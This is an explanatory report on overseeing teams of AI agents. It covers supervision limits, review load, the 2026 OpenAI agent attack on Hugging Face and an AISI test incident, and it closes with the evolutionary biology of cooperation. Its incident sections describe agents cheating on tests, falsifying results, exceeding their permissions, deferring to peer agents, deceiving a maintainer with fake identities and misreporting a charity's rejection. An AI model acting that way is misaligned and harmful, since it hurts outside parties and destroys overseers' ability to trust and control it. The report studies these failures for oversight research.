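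A supervisor may not be able to rely on agents in a team to catch and correct mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from six systems. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failures, no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

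Wang and colleagues used a Claude model to read the traces. It had the information that every run had failed, which may have made the evidence seem more obvious than it was at the time. The study also omits runs in which agents caught a mistake and then succeeded. Still, it suggests that a supervisor should look early, because half the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run, long before the failure became visible.

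An overseer can't rely on error messages to reveal every failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for groups of agents, found that runs with wrong results often finish without any error message. When several AI judges reviewed the final answers, they sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong.

Longer projects bring other problems. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is an outside observer's account of the AI Village as it grew from four agents to 27. The agents wrote onboarding guides but didn't show them to newcomers, and they recorded lessons that they later had to relearn. When asked how they might use a tool for hiring people to do physical tasks, within five minutes they had expanded a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Other agents stopped working too early,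 so the organisers added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

In a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as a sign of approval and exaggerated it each time they used it. Eventually they told people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A manager who asked to see the original email would have quickly discovered the error.

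Human intervention doesn't always work. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, the group voted out an agent that had a technical fault. The next day, an administrator explained that the fault was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded that the expelled agent had "falsely" claimed to have technical problems.

These observations show that a manager's work includes keeping track of the goal, deciding when to stop and checking claims against their source. They come from a public experiment in which the models changed along the way, so they can't establish how common such failures are.

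### How many agents can one person supervise?

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can control "fan-out", a term that Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) use in *Fleet-DAgger*. A simple formula estimates fan-out from neglect time, which is how long an agent can work usefully without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to check its work and give it new instructions.

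While one agent works alone, the supervisor can attend to others. The number she can fit in is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first agent gives:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of review, one person can supervise 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. By the time she has reviewed the other five, the first needs her again. If each review takes 10 minutes, she can supervise only 20/10 + 1 = 3. A company that wants each person to supervise more agents can therefore make the agents work longer unattended or make their work quicker to check.

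The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that agents finish at evenly spaced times. In practice, two may finish together, while at other times none needs attention. Suppose the 20 and 4 minutes are averages and both times vary randomly, following the exponential distribution common in queueing models. With six agents, each then waits nearly 6 minutes on average for the supervisor, although she is idle about a fifth of the time. She completes about 12 reviews an hour instead of 15.

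Switching between agents also takes time, because she has to recall what each one was doing. If this adds 2 minutes to every 4-minute review, fan-out falls from 6 to about 4.3 (20/6 + 1), so she can keep up with only four agents.

Hoque and colleagues studied how to share a few supervisors among many robots. Their method ranks the robots by how badly they need help, and requires a person to stay with a robot for a minimum time before switching. Their best ranking gave priority to robots that were stuck, unsure what to do or at risk of getting stuck. In simulations with 100 robots, it achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives.

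A company could rank its agents in the same way, but an agent that is confidently wrong may never reach the top of the list. Fan-out has the same weakness because it assumes an agent that needs attention will stop or ask for it. When a run fails silently, as many did in MAESTRO, the agent continues with the wrong task while the supervisor's schedule looks fine.

### When the agents depend on one another

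Hoque and colleagues studied a fleet of robots that worked independently, which they distinguished from a group of robots that must coordinate to reach a common goal. The fan-out formula suits two hundred agents handling two hundred separate claims much better than five agents handling one claim.

If agents depend on one another, reviewing one may require reading what the others did. Suppose each review takes 4 minutes plus 1 minute for every other agent in the group. With three agents, a review takes 6 minutes and the formula gives a limit of 20/6 + 1, or about 4.3 agents, so the supervisor can keep up. With four agents, a review takes 7 minutes and the limit falls to about 3.9, so she can't. The extra minute per agent reduces the number she can supervise from six to three.

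A delay in supervision also does more harm in a connected group, because an error can spread to other agents while the supervisor is busy. Stopping one agent for review can leave the others with nothing to do.

With an orchestrator, the supervisor deals with one agent however many subagents it has, so her interaction time may stay at 4 minutes whether there are five subagents or fifty. But she now spends those minutes on the orchestrator's summary, which may leave out whatever went wrong. The formula gives the number of agents a person can keep busy, which is far larger than the number she can understand.

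### What do supervisors report?

Brian Elliott, a former Google executive who advises companies on work, told The Irish Times that he had learned to run no more than two or three agents at once. He had heard people say that engineers should use ten. His limit is close to the fan-out for 10-minute reviews, but one person's experience is weak evidence of how many agents other people could manage, or how many he could manage on other tasks.

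*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, reports a larger survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, conducted for Boston Consulting Group. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. The researchers linked this fatigue to more errors and a greater intention to quit.

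The survey, published in March 2026, relies on people's own reports, and its question asked them to identify both the fatigue and its cause. People who oversee several agents may also already have more demanding jobs. The survey therefore shows that overseeing several agents is associated with fatigue, but not how much of the fatigue the agents caused. AI can also reduce strain, and the researchers found less of this fatigue where it replaced routine tasks.

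Many companies avoid long unsupervised runs. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the systems, agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Interviews with 20 teams suggested that developers gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable.

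Short runs limit fan-out if a person has to review each one. If each step takes half a minute, a ten-step run takes 5 minutes, and a person who spends 4 minutes reviewing each run can supervise only two agents. The survey ran from July to October 2025, so companies may now allow longer runs. It recruited people through events and professional networks. It covered how developers had designed their systems but didn't record how often people approved, corrected or interrupted an agent's work.

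### What happened to review at one company?

Some of the best evidence on actual behaviour comes from a software company's records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

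The company reached the goal after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI tools had written about 90% of them by the end. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

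Because the total grew so much, these percentages don't show how much the absolute numbers changed. People were reviewing more code than before but still falling behind. If the figures all start from early 2025, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps most of the changes the company stopped reviewing were harmless, or the automated reviewers caught the problems people would have caught. But He and colleagues warn that these measures of quality miss some defects and would not show code gradually becoming harder to maintain.

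The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, which were not assigned at random. This comparison is reasonable evidence that AI raised output. The figures on review are simpler comparisons over time at one company that was unusually keen on AI. Because the study covers individual developers using coding tools, it shows how a growing volume of work affects review but doesn't isolate the effect of agents working as a group.

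The records can't show how much attention each change received, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are constantly asked for permission stop paying close attention to the requests. They also argue that supervisors gradually lose the skills they need to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves. Their position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about other kinds of automation.

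If they are right, a company can't treat interaction time as fixed. A supervisor who has lost touch with the work will need longer to check it properly, or will approve it faster without noticing what she has missed. Either way, the fan-out a company measures in the first month may be too high a year later.

### Can agents organise themselves?

There is a serious argument that groups of agents will soon need very little human management. People used to write elaborate prompts that led a model through a task step by step, until newer models became better at planning the steps themselves. Models may likewise learn to organise teams. Also, much of the management in human organisations exists because people have their own ambitions, hold back information and can supervise only a few colleagues. Agents may have fewer of these problems.

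A recent result in mathematics supports this view. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of its agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, has not formally accepted the proof. OpenAI set the goals, put the agents into groups and moved more of them to this problem as they made progress. Within each group, the agents exchanged ideas without anyone directing them. The agents sent about 2.7 million messages in total.

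Anthropic's search for software flaws fits the same pattern, since its agents specialised without being told to. In the game trial, giving the agents a chief executive achieved little. If a company spends months designing an organisation chart for its agents, the next model may make the chart unnecessary.

But agents can have conflicts and fail to share information, and the comparison with human organisations goes too far if it assumes otherwise. Agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another, and most groups of agents choosing between two job candidates failed to use facts that only one member knew. Anthropic points out that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, whereas people often spend a long time in meetings before they start a task.

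The successes also come from tasks with a clear goal and a good way to recognise a correct answer. The agents building a game had neither, and they did badly however the researchers organised them. Models may improve at tasks like the game too, but agents' success with a proof about fluid flow is weak evidence that they can run a claims department.

### Does less management mean less oversight?

People learn a lot about a group by managing it. A claims manager who assigns the tasks in a roof claim knows which agent was supposed to read the policy, so she is more likely to notice if it didn't. If the agents assign the tasks themselves, she knows this only if they record it and she reads the record.

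People may not use the time they save on management to oversee the results more carefully. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers roughly doubled their output, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. This is unsurprising, since the company had set a target for output but none for careful review.

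The loss matters less in the mathematics run. Reading its 2.7 million messages at five seconds each would take 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, but mathematicians can check the proof without them because its correctness doesn't depend on how the agents divided the work. An insurer can't check a disputed claim that way, since it may need to know who read the photographs and why they ruled out an old leak. A correct result also doesn't show that the agents stayed within their permissions, as OpenAI's agents failed to do when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

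Companies that cut management don't have to cut oversight equally everywhere. He and colleagues advise them to set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, similarly argue for matching monitoring to risk, because recording and analysing everything is too expensive. An agent that summarises meetings needs much less monitoring than one that checks loan applications.

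An insurer might let its agents divide up small claims as they like, with a person reviewing only a sample. For large or disputed claims, it could require the agents to record who did what and wait for approval before paying. Its staff could also price a few roof claims themselves each week, so they can still tell when an agent's estimate is wrong.

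## What did the incidents of 2026 show about watching large groups of agents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a program. Many of its tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, found each other and began to cooperate. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not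 intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who noticed what, and when?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | Late in the month, an OpenAI team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test took control of an internal service | A security alert led staff to the test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue |
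| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the service unavailable | Staff discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Agents in new tests set up another message board | OpenAI had approved the restart on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | After another alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

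This account of who noticed what comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI had outside advisers validate key findings, but the independent investigators who studied the agents did not examine the company's response.

The staff who responded on 27 June worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. Staff fixed the security flaws they had found, but agents in the next tests were exchanging messages again within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

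Watching each agent separately can miss conduct spread across several of them. Here, staff also treated related events as separate. Someone who sees a security alert, an outage and an odd message as three unrelated faults has little reason to look for a group of agents.

Most monitoring of the agents was not running, so the case does not show that such monitoring would have failed. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers its products use to block dangerous requests. It also ran the tests without its usual automatic review of risky actions, and its monitoring of agents' written reasoning mostly covered internal coding work. The alerts came from general security tools.

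OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

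### What could investigators reconstruct?

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The three investigators estimate that the transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

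With these records, the investigators could often trace which agent had made a discovery, which agents had read about it and what those readers did next. They had to estimate when individual actions took place because the transcripts did not timestamp them. They examined almost nothing from before 7 July, so they could not establish how the behaviour began.

The investigators could not read every transcript themselves. Many were millions of tokens long, and even if they averaged only one million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 36 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in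 the attack, and the possibility that it had misled the investigators could not be ruled out.

The agents had also developed ways to falsify the recorded results of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified results. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found little sign that they were trying to fool people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. It may be referring to other runs, because Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

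### What did the group add?

Agents in the group could use what others had found. One agent posted login details for Hugging Face accounts and later discovered a way to extract data from the company's servers. After another agent confirmed that it worked, hundreds abandoned other projects to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even long-running agents could not have achieved alone. This is a judgement, because they had no isolated agents to compare the group with.

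Agents could also hand their work to other agents. One agent with little computing budget left gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent later organised hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received tasks from it, directly or through other agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used access keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. An overseer who stops an agent therefore also has to find any notes, keys and code it has left for others.

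Stopping agents may still slow a group down. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, although the agents had also found little that helped them by then.

By sharing information, the agents also spread a mistaken belief. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had.

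### Did agents follow their peers?

Some agents cited other agents' behaviour as a reason to continue. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

That figure alone is a poor measure of how strong peer pressure was. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used it. Many may also have joined because the attack looked promising, since participation jumped just after an agent showed that it could work. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The AI agents classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or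 the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

Other agents clearly influenced some decisions. Some agents agreed to run experiments that others asked for, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. One promised to take part, tried to delay, and apparently gave in when another agent urged it to keep its word.

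Agents could also restrain one another. An agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to request access, but asked the group first. Another agent objected that this would be an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. One agent refused to join the attack.

But none alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead. In the simulated vending contest, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a rival when it had a manager to report to and something to gain. Developers could give agents a clear reporting channel in similar tests to see whether that is enough to make them report problems.

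### Did training teach the agents to defer?

OpenAI trains its leading models to give tasks to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes the agents generalised from this training and began to collaborate even without the tool. The Cooperative AI Foundation puts OpenAI's view more strongly, saying OpenAI believes that training agents to serve as subagents played an important role in making them defer to other agents.

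This explanation is plausible but untested. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. This does not establish that subagent training caused the behaviour, because agents may have learned instead that getting help from others earns rewards.

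Some agents did defer, including one that wrote "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues mention a researcher's suggestion that collaboration training could explain why agents treated requests from others as instructions, but investigating it was outside their scope. To test this directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on subagent tasks, and compare how readily each follows requests from unknown agents.

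### The UK government's test

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

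Most of these actions came from a single agent running on Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to follow. To the maintainer, the agent's actions could have looked like the work of several people. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer. The agent then used a false account to try to discredit the student, but the maintainer rejected the code.

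Only one of the four kinds of behaviour that AISI highlights involved agents cooperating. An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them.

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for watching the agents' actions in real time, so this case also does not show how well such monitoring works. It does show that a persistent agent can deceive people without help from a group. AISI's faster response is only weak evidence that small numbers of agents are easier to stop, because OpenAI's staff had decided in June to let the test continue.

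### How well do the incidents support the Foundation's four lessons?

The Cooperative AI Foundation draws four lessons from these two incidents and an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

The evidence shows that safe agents can form an unsafe group. In the espionage campaign, a hacking group got past Anthropic's safeguards by using Claude to split its work into harmless-looking tasks for subagents. Shen and colleagues also found teams that behaved worse than single agents. The Foundation further claims that the group worsened the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. The evidence only suggests this, because nobody has compared those agents with similar ones that could not communicate.

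The Foundation also argues that many agents can turn harmful at once without having any lasting harmful goal, because they respond alike to the same situation. OpenAI's incident is some evidence for this. Hundreds of agents, nearly all running on one model, joined the attack within hours, apparently just to pass a test. But the evidence does not show how much of this came from agents influencing one another and how much from their responding alike. The Foundation itself cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents easy to limit for now. The Foundation's warning that such failures could one day threaten human survival is speculative.

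The Foundation claims that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. It reasons that agents with ambitious goals need more help and so recruit more, and that the groups that survive attempts to remove them will be the most persistent. OpenAI's agents did seek help when they were stuck, and new agents set up another message board after OpenAI had erased the old one. Their methods became more ambitious, to the point of breaking into another company, but their goal was still to pass the same test. The Foundation calls this evidence mixed.

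Training agents to avoid one kind of failure may make another more likely. Opus 4.8's results in the vending games suggest such a trade-off, but the incidents do not test it. The Foundation also warns that if developers penalise whatever behaviour a monitor catches, agents may learn to hide it. Judging by the incidents, this is speculative. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from a scorer that did not exist, but they described it openly in their reasoning.

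## Why do members of natural collectives work for the group?

A honeybee worker spends her life raising her mother's offspring and usually has none of her own, and a liver cell never becomes an egg or sperm. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so biologists have to explain why it produced members that give up reproduction to serve a group.

One evolutionary explanation is that members of natural collectives work for the group when this passes on their genes at least as well as reproducing alone would. This can happen because the members are close relatives, or because they are unrelated but can reproduce only together.

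### When does a group become an individual?

In a major evolutionary transition, units that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger individual, as cells did in bodies and insects did in colonies. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for such a transition. The members can no longer reproduce outside the group, and they have so little conflict that the group can be treated as having a single purpose.

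Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants meet both conditions, but many cooperative groups don't. Social aphids have little conflict but can breed without their helpers. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies but have too much conflict. West and colleagues judge that human societies meet neither condition.

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, uses a common division between fraternal transitions, in which relatives join together, and egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners do. Bodies and insect colonies arose from fraternal transitions. Animal and plant cells arose from an egalitarian one, in which one cell engulfed another. The engulfed cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's energy.

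### Hamilton's rule

Relatedness, written r, is how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene. In a species where each parent contributes half the genes, an animal's relatedness is 0.5 to its offspring and to its full siblings. Its relatedness to a full sibling's offspring is 0.25, because the sibling passes on only half its genes.

Suppose an animal gives up one offspring of its own (the cost, c = 1) so that a full sibling can raise three extra (the benefit, b = 3). A rare gene that causes this behaviour loses 0.5 copies on average, because the lost offspring would have had an even chance of carrying it. The gene gains 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 copies on average through the extra nieces and nephews, so it spreads.

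In general, the gene gains 0.5 × r × b copies and loses 0.5 × c. Dividing both by 0.5 gives Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours helping when

rb > c

In the example, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. If the animal helped a half-sibling instead, r would be 0.25 and rb only 0.75, so selection would work against the gene.

Relatedness counts only genetic similarity above chance, because helping a random member of the population does not favour the gene over its alternatives. Animals don't need to recognise their relatives for the rule to apply, as long as those they help are usually kin, for example because the young stay where they were born.

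### Relatedness in bodies and colonies

An animal's body grows from one fertilised egg. Each cell division copies the whole genome, so any two cells have a relatedness of 1, apart from new mutations. A cell that gives up its own descendants therefore loses nothing genetically if this lets another cell of the same body leave slightly more descendants.

Some organisms form groups by gathering instead. The cells of *Dictyostelium* slime moulds can live separately for many generations and come together only in harsh conditions, when they build a structure that releases spores. Cells that gather may have different ancestors, so their relatedness can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

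An insect colony usually begins as a family. A young female can stay and raise siblings or leave and raise offspring. Natural selection favors staying if the number of siblings she adds, multiplied by her relatedness to them, exceeds the number of offspring she gives up, multiplied by her relatedness to those. If her mother mated with only one male, her average relatedness to siblings and to offspring is 0.5 in both cases, so she needs to add only slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up.

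Female ants, bees and wasps are more closely related to their full sisters than to their brothers. Males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes, which they pass on whole. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they received from their father and, on average, half of those they received from their mother, so their relatedness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A brother has no father, so a female's relatedness to him is only 0.25. If the colony raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 0.5.

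If the queen mates with two males who father equal numbers of daughters, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings falls to 0.375. She then has to add more than four siblings for every three offspring she gives up (0.5/0.375 ≈ 1.33). Multiple mating therefore makes it harder for helping to evolve, but a large enough benefit can still make up for the lower relatedness.

### What do comparisons between species show?

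If relatedness mattered, worker castes should have evolved mainly where queens mated once. Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2008 by comparing mating habits in 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants and inferring those of their ancestors. In all eight independent origins of colonies with workers that they covered, they inferred that the ancestral females had mated with a single male. Boomsma (2025) cites this result in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* to defend his hypothesis that permanent worker castes evolved only under lifelong monogamy.

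*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that single mating at all eight origins would be unsurprising if most of the ancestral species mated once anyway. Males also developed from unfertilised eggs at all eight origins, but that alone does not show that this trait caused colonies to evolve. However, Hughes and colleagues also found that queens mated with many males only in lineages whose workers had lost the ability to mate. This is harder to explain as a coincidence, and it fits the theory, because workers that can no longer found their own colonies cannot leave when relatedness falls.

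The same critics built a mathematical model in which genes for worker sterility sometimes spread when queens mated twice but not when they mated once. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, traced this to the assumption that such a gene makes every worker expressing it completely sterile. They allowed genes with partial effects and ran 100,000 numerical experiments in each of five settings. Sterility that did not harm the other workers' reproduction never spread only under double mating, but it often spread only under single mating. They note that the sterility of existing workers is a separate question from how a worker caste first evolved.

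*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* combined a model with measurements from a paper wasp. In the model, colonies with workers could evolve even when queens mated two or three times, if the colonies grew fast enough. At the growth rate measured in the wasp, they could evolve only when queens mated once. Monogamy therefore seems to have made the evolution of such colonies much easier, though it may not have been necessary.

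*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared how cells form groups in 168 species. In 149 of them, daughter cells stay with their parent cell, so the group is clonal (relatedness r = 1). In the other 19, separate cells gather and may be less closely related. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had produced species that can complete their life cycle only as a multicellular organism, but none of the five other lineages had. If the nine had been spread at random among the 17 lineages, the chance of all nine being clonal would have been less than 1%.

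Clonal species had about six times as many cell types as non-clonal ones and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Complex bodies, such as those of animals and plants, have evolved only in clonal lineages. But such bodies have evolved just five times, and Fisher and colleagues found no statistically significant link between relatedness and complexity.

Comparisons like these cannot rule out other causes. For example, clonal groups usually start from a single cell, which may also help the cells coordinate as they develop. Some experimental work does support the role of relatedness itself. Fisher and colleagues cite work in which *Dictyostelium* lost its cooperative spore-bearing structure when researchers kept it at low relatedness. But cooperation also has to bring a benefit. High relatedness alone is not enough, since three of the 12 clonal lineages never made the transition.

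### Partners that are unrelated but reproduce together

The ancestor of mitochondria was not related to the cell that engulfed it, so Hamilton's rule does not explain why either would help the other. Their interests became aligned because they reproduced together.

Suppose a bacterium lives inside a host cell and can spread only to that cell's descendants. If it supplies energy that lets its host leave 12 descendants instead of 10, its own descendants inherit 12 hosts instead of 10. If it harms its host, its descendants inherit fewer hosts. A bacterium that could easily move to new hosts would lose much less by harming its current one.

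Relatedness still matters among the bacteria. If a host contains two strains and only one supplies energy, both still end up in all 12 descendants. The strain that supplies nothing can use the energy it saves to multiply faster and gradually replace the other. Shared reproduction therefore works best when all the bacteria in a host are clones. West and colleagues note that hosts can also keep less related partners cooperative through sanctions, such as giving fewer resources to those that contribute less.

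Partners that always reproduce together can also lose the ability to live apart. Mitochondria and plastids, which include the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants, descend from bacteria. *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* describes how many of their genes moved into the host's nucleus, while others disappeared. By contrast, peas and other legumes can grow without the bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, so West and colleagues do not count this partnership as a major transition.

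Mitochondria and their hosts still have different interests in two respects. The first arises because each cell contains many mitochondria, which compete with one another. A mutation that makes mitochondrial DNA copy itself faster can spread within the cell even if it reduces the cell's energy supply, according to *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria*. In most species, offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which makes the mitochondria in each cell more alike and so limits this competition. Biologists disagree about whether the pattern evolved for that reason. It may instead have evolved because it helped selection remove harmful mutations.

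The second concerns males. Mitochondria usually pass only through the mother, while genes in the nucleus pass through both parents. Many flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds. A mitochondrial gene that stops such a plant from making pollen loses nothing, and it gains if the plant then makes more seeds. But genes in the nucleus lose a way of reaching the next generation.

In animals, the evidence for this conflict is weaker. *A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility* describes a mitochondrial mutation in fruit flies that reduces male fertility. Such a mutation can persist without helping the mitochondria, because males do not pass them on. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation* reports only one clear animal case of complete male sterility caused by mitochondria, also in fruit flies. It is uncertain whether that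 mutation helps the mitochondria spread.

### How much conflict was there at the beginning?

Biologists disagree about whether early bodies and colonies had to overcome conflict among their members. Leo Buss argued that early bodies had to suppress competition among their cells. *4. The social organism* contrasts this with the view, based on Hamilton's work, that the cells' interests were already aligned because they were clones.

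Bourke and Boomsma both think that conflict between cells became a danger only when bodies grew larger and became vulnerable to cancer. The first bodies were small, so their cells had divided only a few times and had few new mutations.

Boomsma and Bourke disagree about the role of conflict in the origin of colonies. Boomsma argues that it played almost no part there either, because a worker whose mother mates for life with one male is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. Bourke accepts this for the decision to stay and help, but points out that becoming a permanent worker involves two further decisions, and that the family members' interests differ over both. The values below are for termites, in which both sexes have two parents.

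| Decision | What the individual compares | Why others may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and help, or leave | Siblings (0.5) with her own offspring (0.5) | Workers have no conflict with one another over this |
| Develop into a worker or a queen | A sister's offspring (0.25) with her own (0.5) | Adults are equally related to all the larvae, so they don't share her preference for becoming a queen herself |
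| Replace the old queen or not | Her own offspring (0.5) with siblings (0.5) | The queen would exchange offspring (0.5) for grandoffspring (0.25), and the other workers would exchange siblings (0.5) for nieces and nephews (0.25) |

In a body grown from one cell, every value in the table would be 1, so none of these disagreements would arise.

Differing interests do not always lead to a struggle. Adults may control how larvae develop, so that a larva that would gain by becoming a queen cannot become one. The conflict over replacing the queen can also arise only if a worker mates with an outsider. Boomsma argues that permanent castes evolved only in families closed to outsiders, and the insects' family tree provides some support for this. Bourke replies that nobody has established that all the ancestral families were closed, and that workers of some species, including bumblebees, still have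 the organ for storing sperm.

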